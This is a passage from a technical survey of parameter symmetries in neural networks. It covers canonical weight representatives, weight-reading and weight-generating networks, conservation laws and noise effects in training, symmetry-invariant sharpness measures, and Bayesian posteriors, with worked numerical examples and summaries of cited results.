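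Jumps can also make learning from canonical weights harder. Sverdlov and colleagues measure this with the covering number, the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover all possible inputs. A larger covering number gives a weaker guarantee that a model will do well on new examples. With a discontinuous rule, the covering number can be as large as it would be with no rule. Dictionary order, for example, sorts points by their first coordinate and uses the others only to break ties, so small changes to nearly equal first coordinates can rearrange all the points.

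For 100 points in a unit square, covering the representatives chosen by dictionary order takes at least 2¹⁰¹ balls of radius ¼, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, where distance is the largest coordinate difference. Covering the quotient space takes at most 176,851. Sorting the points along a Hilbert curve, a winding path that fills the square, also keeps the number of balls from growing exponentially with the number of points.

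These figures are less informative for real neurons, which often have hundreds of coordinates. The bound for the quotient is polynomial in the number of points, but its degree grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Sverdlov and colleagues also caution that their guarantees may not be tight.

### Averaging over several representatives

We can run a program on several orders and average its outputs instead of choosing one order. Dym and colleagues prove that, for points with at least two coordinates, an equally weighted average over fewer than all the orders is discontinuous for some continuous program.

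Unequal weights require much less computation. Dym and colleagues' weighted frames sort the points along several directions and give each resulting order a weight proportional to the smallest gap between the points in that direction. The order along a direction changes only when two points tie, and its weight is then zero.

For the neurons p and −p, a horizontal and a vertical direction are enough. At 89°, the order along the horizontal direction has a weight of about 0.017, and the order along the vertical direction has a weight of about 0.983. At 90° the horizontal order switches, but its weight is zero there, so the switch causes no jump.

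In general, n(d − 1) directions suffice if no two points coincide, and almost any choice of directions works. For a layer of 512 neurons with 12 numbers each, 5,632 orders are enough, instead of all 512! possible orders. The method makes the program's output continuous but does not produce a canonical set of weights. Averaging the reordered weights themselves can change the function. For example, when p is at 135°, the horizontal and vertical orders are opposite and count equally, so the average would be two zero vectors.

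Dym and colleagues tested weighted frames on handwritten digits, each turned into 100 points in random order. A network that received the points sorted from left to right classified 85.6% of the digits correctly. With a weighted frame, accuracy was 75.5% with one randomly drawn order per digit, 85.6% with five and 88.4% with 25. The continuous method was therefore about three percentage points more accurate than sorting, but it required 25 network evaluations per digit instead of one.

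Rescaling needs a different treatment because scales cannot be drawn uniformly from all positive numbers. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (Shumaylov, Zaika et al., 2024) extends weighted averages to groups with this problem by choosing representatives that minimize an energy. Balancing fits this approach, with the sum of squared weights as the energy, although the paper's experiments concern images and differential equations.

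### Networks that read weights

Choosing a representative is unnecessary if the program itself ignores the redundancy. It can use invariants, such as the product uvᵀ or the network's outputs at a fixed list of inputs, which vary continuously with the weights. It can also apply the same continuous function g to every neuron and add up the results:

g(w₁, b₁, a₁) + … + g(wₕ, bₕ, aₕ)

The sum does not depend on the order of the neurons. Researchers have built on this idea to design neural networks that take other networks' weights as input. If such a network returns one value for the whole input network, reordering the input network's neurons leaves the value unchanged. If it returns new weights, reordering those neurons reorders the output in the same way, a property called equivariance.

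*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) surveys the main designs. DWSNets and neural functionals use specially constructed layers, while graph metanetworks treat neurons as nodes and weights as edges. ScaleGMN also respects rescaling and sign changes. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) relaxes strict equivariance to gain flexibility, while keeping weights that represent the same function equivalent.

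Dayan and colleagues prove that most of the designs that respect only the reordering of neurons can approximate the same maps, and that they can approximate any continuous quantity that depends only on the network's function. They cannot approximate some other quantities that do not depend on neuron order, but only when biases are tied. For distinct biases, the proof builds the sorting rule inside the reader, so canonical order is still useful as a step in the theory.

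Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, compared several approaches on small ReLU networks that each represent an image as a function of position. The readers had to recognize the image, first from the original weights and then after random reordering and rescaling:

| Input to the reader | Type of reader | Shapes, before / after | Digits, before / after |
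| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw weights | Linear | 32.5% / 20.0% | 13.5% / 7.0% |
| Normalized and sorted weights | Linear | 71.7% / 71.7% | 33.5% / 33.5% |
| Statistics of normalized weights | Linear | 97.5% / 97.5% | 33.5% / 33.5% |
| Unordered neurons | Neural | 96.7% / 20.0% | 68.5% / 20.0% |
| Unordered normalized neurons | Neural | 95.0% / 95.0% | 69.0% / 69.0% |
| Outputs at 81 positions | Linear | 100% / 100% | 74.0% / 74.0% |

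Rescaling still caused errors in the reader that ignored neuron order. Normalizing the scale fixed this with little or no downside. When both used a linear reader, sorting the neurons did worse than order-free statistics on shapes and tied with them on digits. The neural reader's advantage on digits may therefore come from its greater flexibility rather than from avoiding a canonical order. Reading the function's outputs worked best on both tasks, but it requires running the network and knowing which inputs to try.

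### Generating weights

The same choice arises for models trained on a collection of networks to generate new weights. In *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, Erdogan (2025) aligns the networks to a common reference and scales each neuron's incoming weight vector to norm 1, so that it lies on a sphere. One of Erdogan's generators is restricted to these spheres, and another is not. On harder tasks, individual generated networks did not perform as well as trained ones, but averaging the predictions of several generated networks gave comparable results.

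In *DeepWeightFlow*, Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026) found that alignment helps only small generators. Digit classifiers generated by the smallest one reached 57.8% accuracy with alignment and 25.5% without it. Those generated by the largest reached 96.17% with alignment and 96.19% without it.

Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, came to a different conclusion with a much larger collection. They trained generators on 10,000 separately trained digit classifiers, whose average accuracy was 95.9%:

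| Generator | Accuracy without alignment | Accuracy with alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWeightFlow | 10.9% | 72.9% |
| Equivariant graph metanetwork | 94.4% | 94.3% |

Alignment makes no real difference to the equivariant generator, and Piven and colleagues prove that it leaves the expected training objective unchanged.

Memorization may explain much of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues mostly trained on only 100 networks. Piven and colleagues found that on small collections, ordinary generators reached high accuracy by producing near-copies of the training networks, which doesn't require learning anything about neuron order. But Gupta and colleagues report that their generated networks make different errors from the originals, so memorization may not explain their results.

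The evidence favours equivariance for small networks, but its computational demands grow quickly with network size. Piven and colleagues' graph representation needs a lot of memory, and they leave large models to future work. Gupta and colleagues used a plain generator and compressed weights to produce a language model with 118 million parameters, and alignment made almost no difference for that model.

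## Which of the equivalent weight settings does training select?

Balancing and sorting are deliberate ways to choose a representative. Ordinary training also selects one of the equivalent settings, and the choice depends on the starting weights, the step size, weight decay and the randomness of the data.

### A quantity that training conserves

For the neuron a·ReLU(wx + b), the loss is the same at (sw, sb, a/s) for every positive s, so its rate of change with s is zero. At s = 1 this gives

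w·g_w + b·g_b − a·g_a = 0

where g_w, g_b and g_a are the derivatives of the loss. In the earlier example with input 4 and target 10, the gradient at (3, −6, 2) is (32, 8, 24), and indeed 96 − 48 − 48 = 0.

Gradient flow is an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus its derivative, so the rate of change of w² + b² − a² is −2 times the left-hand side above. The imbalance

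C = w² + b² − a²

therefore stays constant throughout training. For a neuron with many connections, C is the squared norm of the incoming weights and bias minus the squared norm of the outgoing weights. Zhao and colleagues credit this law to Simon Du and co-authors (2018). It holds for any data and any differentiable loss, and for each neuron of a deep network, because the derivation uses only the rescaling symmetry.

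The value of C identifies a point on the orbit. For the example neuron, C = 45s² − 4/s², which increases from minus infinity to infinity as s grows, so each value occurs exactly once. The balanced setting has C = 0. Gradient flow keeps C at the value set by the starting weights, so training ends at the point with that value on whichever orbit it reaches.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) solves the simplest case, a linear network u·v·x that learns to multiply its input by a fixed number. If that number is 6, training from (u, v) = (2, 1) leads to about (2.77, 2.16), and training from (1, 2) leads to about (2.16, 2.77). Both results give the same function, but in each one the weight that started larger is still larger.

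For two linear layers W₂W₁x, every entry of the matrix

W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

stays constant. The diagonal entries are the imbalances of the individual neurons, and the others compare pairs of neurons. With ReLU between the layers, only the diagonal entries remain constant in general.

### How many conservation laws are there?

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, show how to count the independent conservation laws. They first collect every direction in which gradient flow could move the parameters on some dataset. Switching between datasets can move the parameters in further directions, much as a driver can shift a car sideways by moving back and forth with the wheels turned. The number of independent laws is the number of parameters minus the number of independent directions, including those gained by switching.

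For a bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer, this gives exactly one law per neuron. For two linear layers, the matrix above contains all the laws. Numerical computations suggest that the known laws are also complete for deeper linear and ReLU networks, but Marcotte and colleagues do not prove this.

There can be fewer conservation laws than symmetries. Two 2 × 2 linear layers have eight parameters and four independent symmetries. Gradient flow can push the parameters in four directions, and switching between these adds a fifth, which leaves three of the eight dimensions for conservation laws. The symmetry without a law is rotation. Nguyen and Montúfar explain that the gradient of a conserved quantity must point along a symmetry direction everywhere. This is impossible for a rotation, because a function whose gradient always pointed around a circle would keep rising and yet return to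 its starting value. They also prove that every conservation law comes from a symmetry, at least locally.

Attention has the same gap. For a head of size 64 without biases or rotary position encoding, the symmetry group has 8,192 dimensions, but Nguyen and Montúfar's theorem gives only 4,160 conserved quantities.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues found in 2026 that only some hidden symmetries of ReLU networks give conserved quantities. Neurons that are always on behave like a linear layer and have the same kind of conserved matrix, as long as their weights and biases keep the signs that hold them on. Shifting a masked crease gives no conserved quantity. The shift adds t to a first-layer bias and subtracts t·v from a second-layer bias, where v is the weight between the neurons. A conserved quantity would need a derivative of −v with respect to the second-layer bias, so it would depend on v. But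 its derivative with respect to v would have to be zero, because the shift doesn't change v.

### Finite steps and weight decay

Real training takes finite steps. After a step of size η, the terms proportional to η still cancel, but the squares do not:

new C = C + η²·(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²)

Here g_in is the gradient for the incoming parameters, including the bias, and g_out is the gradient for the outgoing ones. At (3, −6, 2), a step of size 0.001 raises C from 41 to 41.0005. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed for the same amount of training but quarters the change in C per step, so the total drift roughly halves.

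This drift raises C while the incoming gradient is larger and lowers C while the outgoing gradient is larger, so it favours the point where the two gradients are equal, which is not necessarily the balanced setting. For the example neuron, it is instead the point on the orbit with the smallest gradient. The drift stops once the neuron fits its single data point, because the gradient is then zero.

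Nguyen and Montúfar measured the drift in a small language model with six layers and six attention heads per layer. They trained it on Shakespeare's text for 20,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent, with a step size of 0.01 and no weight decay. As a control, they also tracked the sums of the matrices whose differences gradient flow conserves. The differences between query and key matrices drifted much less than the sums. The same was true for value and output matrices in four of the six layers, but in the other two it held only for the first 5,000 steps.

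Weight decay of strength λ adds −λ times each weight to the flow. If it includes the biases, C shrinks at rate 2λ:

C(t) = C(0)·e^(−2λt)

With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, weight decay halves the imbalance in about 6,900 steps. Weight decay commonly leaves out the biases, in which case the decay term in the equation for C is −2λ(w² − a²). This term is zero when w² = a², which means the weights are balanced without counting the bias.

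The law fails for adaptive optimizers even when the steps are very small. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so its first step moves every parameter by about η. At (3, −6, 2), this step changes C by about 10η. For η = 0.001, the change is about 0.01, which is 20 times the change under gradient descent.

Momentum gives the parameters velocities, and *Keep the Momentum* (2024) finds conservation laws that involve these velocities and time as well as the weights. Rotations give no conservation law under gradient flow, but with momentum they give one similar to the conservation of angular momentum. The neuron's imbalance is generally no longer constant.

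### What gradient noise selects

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. The loss on each minibatch has the same rescaling symmetry as the full loss, so the terms proportional to η cancel at every step. The noise therefore affects C only through the squared gradients, which make it drift with little random wandering.

For the linear network u·v·x, the gradients are q·v and q·u, where q is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uv. One step then gives exactly

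new C = (1 − η²q²)·C, where C = u² − v²

With the full dataset, q approaches zero as training converges, so C stops changing. Minibatches and noisy labels keep q fluctuating, so C keeps shrinking. If q is typically about 2 and η is 0.05, each step removes about 1% of the imbalance, which halves it in 69 steps.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) proves this decay in a continuous-time approximation of SGD. The speed of the decay is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Replacing SGD's noise with independent random noise added to the parameters makes the two weights drift apart in size.

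When the incoming and outgoing weights are vectors, the theorem predicts that the two sides have equal gradient noise, but no longer that they have equal norms. The researchers tested this on a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 20 outputs, trained to reproduce its input from noisy targets. The two noise terms became equal, while the norms of the two layers became only approximately equal.

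*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to a broad class of continuous symmetries. It proves that, apart from degenerate cases, each orbit of a one-parameter symmetry in this class has exactly one point where the drift is zero, and that the drift leads towards this point. In the paper's matrix factorization experiments, SGD ended close to the predicted point, while full-batch gradient descent from the same start ended an order of magnitude away.

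The theorem compares only points on the same orbit, so it does not show that different initializations lead to the same function, although Ziyin and colleagues describe the selected point as independent of initialization. If the network fits every example exactly, the noise vanishes, which can leave the scale where it was. Ziyin and colleagues consider such fits irrelevant to large language models, which are trained on far more text than they could fit exactly.

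For some symmetries, training pushes the weights toward infinity. Batch normalization makes the network's output independent of the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector, so the gradient g is perpendicular to that vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, each gradient step with learning rate η increases the vector's squared length by η²‖g‖². The vector grows indefinitely unless weight decay counteracts it.

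### Entropic forces

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, describe the same drift as a force. Training with a small but finite step size approximately follows gradient flow on a modified loss:

loss + (η/4) · average of ‖minibatch gradient‖²

They call the second term an effective entropy, by analogy with thermodynamics, and the push it produces an entropic force. The original loss is constant along a rescaling orbit, so without weight decay the second term alone determines the preferred point, which is the one with the smallest average squared gradient.

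With weight decay, they prove that every neuron of a ReLU network satisfies a compromise at any local minimum of the modified loss:

η · (average ‖g_in‖² − average ‖g_out‖²) = 2λ · C

At a minimum of the approximate loss, the gradients are balanced if there is no weight decay, and the weights are balanced if there is decay and the steps are very small. This is a theorem, but experiments must show whether training reaches such a minimum. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on images of handwritten digits, with labels from another network, the gradients became more balanced as the entropy term fell. The theory also fits what happened when researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The gradients grew when they lowered the step size after 100 epochs, as expected if smaller steps weaken the penalty on the gradients. A second reduction after 150 epochs had little effect.

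Their most striking theorem covers only deep linear networks. Two such networks can have different depths and widths and train on differently transformed versions of the same data. At the global minimum of the modified loss, without weight decay and in the limit of small steps, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale. The result fails if weight decay selects the solution instead of noise. For nonlinear networks, the evidence is observational. Six-layer tanh networks trained on transformed digits developed closely matching layers, and two pretrained vision transformers with 86 and 300 million parameters had partly similar layers. The transformer comparison cannot show that noise caused the similarity.

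Ziyin and colleagues conclude that using conservation laws to explain SGD is questionable unless the steps are infinitely small. Their conclusion is correct for the final state if training is noisy and runs long enough. But in Nguyen and Montúfar's language model, many of the laws still held approximately after 20,000 steps, so the starting scale can persist through an entire training run.

### Points where neurons vanish or merge

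Some parameter settings are unchanged by a symmetry, such as swapping two identical neurons or flipping the signs of a tanh neuron whose parameters are all zero. Starting from such a setting, gradient descent cannot break the symmetry. For instance, two identical neurons receive identical gradients, so they stay identical.

Weight decay can make these points attractive. A very small tanh neuron without a bias contributes about a·w·x to the output, which changes the loss by about k·a·w, where k depends on the data. The neuron can therefore lower the loss by at most |k|·|a·w|. Its weight-decay penalty is (λ/2)(a² + w²), which is at least λ·|a·w|. If λ exceeds |k|, the penalty is larger than the reduction in loss, and the neuron shrinks to zero.

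Noise can have a similar effect. Suppose two neurons are nearly identical, and each minibatch multiplies the gap between them by either 0.5 or 1.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the expected gap grows. But one step of each kind multiplies the gap by 0.8, so after 100 steps the gap is typically about 70,000 times smaller.

According to Zhao and colleagues, Liu Ziyin developed a general theory of such points in 2024, covering rescaling, rotation and reordering. Under this theory, training is provably biased toward them when weight decay or gradient noise is strong. A network with merged or vanished neurons can compute fewer functions than its size suggests. Zhao and colleagues report that removing the symmetries with small perturbations can prevent this loss of capacity.

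### Does training fix the gauge?

Only part of the freedom in the weights gets a definite value from training:

| Freedom | What determines the result |
| --- | --- |
| Scale of a ReLU neuron | The start under gradient flow; in the long run, noise and weight decay |
| Order of the neurons | The start |
| Sign of a tanh neuron | The start |
| Rotation within linear layers | No conserved quantity, and no preference from SGD or weight decay |
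| Position of a masked crease | No conserved quantity, but weight decay on the biases prefers one position |

If we reorder the neurons of the starting network and train on the same minibatches, the trained network is the same up to that reordering. This also holds for Adam, because it applies the same rule to every parameter. The usual random initialization treats all neurons in a layer alike, so training is equally likely to produce them in any order.

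Rotations also leave the entropy term unchanged, since they preserve the norm of the gradient. Adam's updates do depend on the rotation, because Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, but we can't infer from this which rotated version it selects.

For the masked crease in the earlier example, the two biases are t and −1 − t. The sum of their squares is smallest at t = −½, which puts the crease at x₁ = ½.

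Even for scale, the comparison with gauge fixing is imperfect. Equivalent starts can already diverge after one training step, and the difference can last until the end of training. The four settings below all start as 6·ReLU(x − 2), and under gradient flow all learn to output 10 at x = 4:

| Start (w, b, a) | C | Final slope | Final crease | Final output at x = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
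| (30, −60, 0.2) | 4,500 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| (3, −6, 2) | 41 | 5.34 | 2.13 | 4.66 |
| (1.64, −3.28, 3.66) | 0 | 5.51 | 2.18 | 4.49 |
| (1, −2, 6) | −31 | 5.53 | 2.19 | 4.47 |

In the first row, almost all the gradient falls on the outgoing weight, so the slope changes and the crease stays in place. In the last row, the incoming weight and the bias change most, so the crease moves.

Marcotte and colleagues give an equation that explains this dependence. Let z = (aw, ab) be the pair of products that rescaling leaves unchanged. While the neuron is on at every training input, z moves at the rate

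−(a²·I + zzᵀ/a²)·∇ℓ, where a² = −C/2 + √(C²/4 + ‖z‖²)

and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The scale of the starting weights enters only through C. For (3, −6, 2) the formula gives a² = −20.5 + 24.5 = 4, and for (1, −2, 6) it gives a² = 15.5 + 20.5 = 36, as it should.

The four functions differ because many functions fit a single data point with zero loss. Lebeurrier and colleagues also train the same kind of neuron to reproduce ReLU(x) on normally distributed inputs, where only one function has zero loss. Rescaling the initial weights then changes the path and speed of training, but not the function that gives zero loss. Larger networks can usually fit the training data with many functions, so the scale of the initial weights can matter more. Lebeurrier and colleagues cite *Path-SGD* for the finding that extreme rescalings of balanced initial weights can lead to arbitrarily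 poor performance on new data.

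## Do flatness, distance and probability depend on the representative?

Researchers often describe a trained network by quantities they compute from its weights, such as how flat the loss is around them, how far they are from another network's weights, or how probable they are given the data. These quantities can differ between settings that compute the same function. A linear network a·b·x that learns to output 1 at x = 1 is enough to show this. Its squared error is

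(ab − 1)²

which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is a common measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness. On the curve the trace is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute f(x) = x.

### The argument against flatness

A long-standing idea is that flat minima generalize better, meaning that a network does better on new data if its training loss rises slowly around the solution. The loss on new data is a slightly different surface, and a small shift matters less in a wide valley than in a narrow one. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that positive rescaling undermines three common definitions of flatness for ReLU networks. The same problems appear in the small example:

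| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace of the Hessian | 4 | 200.02 |
| Highest loss within distance 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Area of the connected region with loss below 0.01 | infinite | infinite |

Rescaling can make the trace as large as we like, and in a deep network it can make many of the Hessian's eigenvalues large at once. The second measure fails because the minimum (10, 0.1) is only 0.1 away from (10, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. The third is the same for every minimum. The loss is below 0.01 where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the part of this strip between a = 1 and a = 10 has an area of 0.46. Each further tenfold increase in a adds another 0.46, so the total area is infinite.

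For every minimum that generalizes well, there is therefore a sharp one that generalizes equally well. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among the minima that standard training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter, but they argue that flatness can't explain this until someone specifies how to measure it. They could not construct the same problem for a measure based on the highest loss within a random subspace.

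Along the curve, though, rescaling can't lower the trace below 4, its value at the balanced setting, so one could compare functions at their flattest representatives. Most replies to Dinh and colleagues instead redefine sharpness so that every representative of a function has the same sharpness.

### Measuring changes relative to the weights

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, measure the change in each weight as a fraction of that weight. Their adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss when the weights change from w to w + ε, with

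√(Σ (εᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

Changing a by a fraction p and b by a fraction q multiplies ab by (1 + p)(1 + q), so with ρ = 0.1 the adaptive sharpness is 0.0214 at every point on the curve.

To test the measure, Kwon and colleagues trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). They then compared the networks' ranking by sharpness with their ranking by generalization gap, which is the loss on new data minus the loss on training data. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair, was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. The improvement was largest across different strengths of weight decay, where the correlation rose from −0.297 to 0.534. That fits the idea that scale had distorted the ordinary measure, since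 weight decay acts directly on scale.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from why flatness should matter in the first place. They split the network into a part that computes features φ and a layer w that reads them. For any matrix A,

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ

so a small change in the features has the same effect as a small change in the weights. If the training data are representative, the features of a new example look like slightly altered features of a training example. A loss that barely responds to changes in w then also barely responds to the step from old examples to new ones. But this works only if the correct label stays the same for nearby features.

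The changes wA are proportional to w, so the resulting measure, relative flatness, combines the second derivatives with the size of the weights. For a single weight b, it is b² times the second derivative, which equals b²·2a² = 2 everywhere on the curve. It measures flatness in only one layer, but on CIFAR-10 it correlated with generalization more strongly than earlier flatness measures did.

### Distance between orbits

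The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function but are 9.04 apart. We could instead define the distance between two orbits by how close their points get. For reordering, this is the distance that remains after the best alignment. For rescaling, it is useless because it can be zero between different functions. The points (a, 1/a) and (a, 2/a) are 1/a apart, so the curves ab = 1 and ab = 2 come arbitrarily close as a grows, and the distance between the functions x and 2x would be zero.

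A Riemannian metric avoids this by giving each small step a length that can depend on where the step starts. If rescaling never changes these lengths, the metric also defines distances in the quotient space. Two metrics that qualify, written as squared lengths of a step (da, db), are

(da/a)² + (db/b)²  and  b²·da² + a²·db²

Under the first metric, the curves ab = p and ab = q are |ln(q/p)|/√2 apart, and under the second they are |q − p|/√2 apart. The curves ab = x and ab = 2x are therefore as far apart as ab = 10x and ab = 20x under the first metric, but only a tenth as far apart under the second. Removing the symmetry doesn't leave a unique distance.

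The same is true of sharpness. If G is the matrix of the metric and H is the Hessian, the trace of G⁻¹H measures sharpness relative to the metric. At the minima of (ab − 3)², this trace is 36 under the first metric and 4 under the second, whichever representative we use.

### Changing coordinates is not the same as using a symmetry

A symmetry takes one point of parameter space to another, whereas a change of coordinates gives the same point new numbers. In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) prove that the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum, where G is any metric and H is the Hessian, don't depend on the coordinates as long as we convert G along with H.

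For example, let u = a/10 and v = 10b. The loss becomes (uv − 1)², and the point (10, 0.1) gets the coordinates (1, 1). If we forget about the metric, the trace appears to have fallen from 200.02 to 4. But the ordinary squared length da² + db² is now 100·du² + 0.01·dv², so the trace of G⁻¹H is

2/100 + 2/0.01 = 200.02

as before. This settles the objection about coordinates but not the one about symmetry, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. The points with a = b = 1 and with a = 10 and b = 0.1 still have traces of 4 and 200.02 under the ordinary metric. To make them agree, we need a metric that the symmetry itself preserves.

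### Natural gradient

Such a metric can come from the network's outputs. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) defines the length of a step in the quotient space as the change it causes in the outputs on a sample of inputs. The Fisher metric is similar but measures the change in the predicted probabilities. Natural gradient descent takes the steepest step under the Fisher metric instead of under ordinary distance.

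Suppose the network a·b·x should output 2 at x = 1 instead of 1, and take one step of size 0.01:

| | From (1, 1) | From (10, 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output after an ordinary gradient step | 1.040 | 3.001 |
| Output after a natural gradient step | 1.020 | 1.020 |

The agreement in the second row is exact only for infinitely small steps.

Steps along an orbit change no prediction, so their Fisher length is zero. For this network, the Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is zero, so it has no inverse, and many different steps qualify as the natural gradient step. The table uses the shortest in ordinary distance. Wang and Wang resolve the ambiguity similarly for transformers, using ordinary distance to decide which directions are perpendicular to an orbit.

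*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) contains a lemma that sharpness under the Fisher metric stays the same when a change of weights preserves the function. But Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the Fisher matrix is not a valid metric on the parameter space of overparameterized networks. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which makes sharpness depend partly on the representative again. In the original example, adding 0.1 times the identity gives a trace of G⁻¹H of 1.90 at (1, 1) and 2.00 at (10, 0.1).

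### Sharpness in transformers

Adaptive sharpness corrects for scale but not for the invertible matrices that act on attention heads. Suppose the output is the dot product of two weight vectors g and h, and the loss is (g·h − 1)². Rotating both vectors by the same angle doesn't change the output or the loss. For small ρ, the average-case version of adaptive sharpness is proportional to a sum over the weights, where each term is the squared weight times the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. This sum is 4 at g = h = (1, 0) and 2 after both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees.

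da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, propose geodesic sharpness, which takes the whole group of matrices into account. They choose a metric that the group preserves and consider only starting directions perpendicular to the orbit. From the trained weights they follow a geodesic, the straightest path under the metric, for a length of at most ρ, and look for the path with the largest rise in loss. In the example (ab − 1)² with the first metric above, a geodesic multiplies a and b by the same factor, and the geodesic sharpness for ρ = 0.1 is 0.0231. Replacing the geodesic with a straight line gives 0.0214, the adaptive sharpness. For attention no exact formula for the geodesics is known, so the researchers approximate them with a curve that includes second-order terms.

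They tested two metrics, which are the matrix versions of the two above, on three collections of models:

- 50 diagonal networks, which multiply pairs of weights as in the example, trained on synthetic data
- 72 vision transformers, all fine-tuned from the image model CLIP on ImageNet with different training settings
- 35 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another

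The rank correlations with the generalization gap were:

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first metric | Geodesic, second metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| Vision transformers | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Accounting for the symmetry made every correlation stronger, but the first two rows are negative, which means that sharper models tended to generalize better. Only the BERT models followed the usual expectation that flatter models generalize better, and their correlation of 0.38 means that the rankings by sharpness and by generalization agree on about 69% of pairs. Da Silva and colleagues can't yet predict the sign of the correlation for a given task, and they accept that this limits the measure as a predictor.

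### What evidence remains for flatness?

Experiments on large models raise doubts about flatness beyond those caused by rescaling. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested several versions of adaptive sharpness on image and language models. For 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, sharpness had a near-zero or negative correlation with test error. Sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. In several cases, sharper models also did better on data unlike the training data.

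They also describe a scale problem that doesn't come from a symmetry. Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by a large number drives both the loss and the sharpness towards zero. Because this changes the function, no quotient by function-preserving symmetries removes the effect, but normalizing the scores does.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares solutions found by training on small and large datasets. Solutions from the large dataset tend to be sharp minima on the loss surface of the small one, yet they generalize better than any of the flat minima found in the experiments. According to the paper, training on little data reaches flat minima because they take up more volume and are easier to find.

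In theory, whether flatness implies generalization depends on the data and the architecture. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, find cases in which it provably does for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In other cases, some of the flattest networks generalize badly. Training that explicitly seeks flatness fails to generalize in some of these cases but still generalizes well in others, so flatness can't fully explain its success.

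The most explicit argument in favour of flatness on the quotient space comes from Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*. It concerns networks that fit their training data exactly, with squared error as the loss:

1. If SGD with batch size B and step size η is stable at a solution, the sharpness there is at most 2B/η.
2. Low sharpness limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the training inputs.
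3. If the training inputs cover the input distribution densely enough, this limits the error on new data.

The SGD in the first step moves in the quotient space, unlike ordinary SGD. The limit in the second step also depends on the size of the chosen representative's first weight matrix, so a poor choice weakens the guarantee. Miyagawa checked the first step on a small ReLU network with 27 combinations of step size and batch size. All 11 stable combinations satisfied the bound, as the theorem requires, but the experiment did not test whether flatter networks generalize better.

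*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls invariance under rescaling necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure, and the evidence supports this. Measures that are not invariant under symmetry can change while generalization stays the same. Invariant measures correlate with generalization in the expected direction in some collections of models, but in others they show no correlation or the opposite one.

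### Copies of the posterior

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all weight settings instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior, usually an independent Gaussian with mean zero for each weight. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the data given the weights. To make a prediction, the network averages its outputs over the posterior.

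Equivalent settings of the weights have the same likelihood, so their posterior densities can differ only if their prior densities do. A Gaussian prior with equal variance within each layer does not depend on the order of the neurons. Every peak of the posterior therefore has h! equally high copies for a hidden layer of h neurons, and about 10²³³³ for two hidden layers of 512 neurons each.

The density of the Gaussian prior varies along a scaling orbit. With a variance of 1, it is about 2 × 10²¹ times as high at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1). The density is highest at the balanced point, because a Gaussian prior has the same effect as weight decay.

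However, to compare the probabilities of functions, we need to add up the prior over each orbit rather than use the density at the best representative. From the function x to the function 2x, the density at the best representative, the balanced setting, falls by a factor of 2.7, but the total over the orbit falls by a factor of 3.7.

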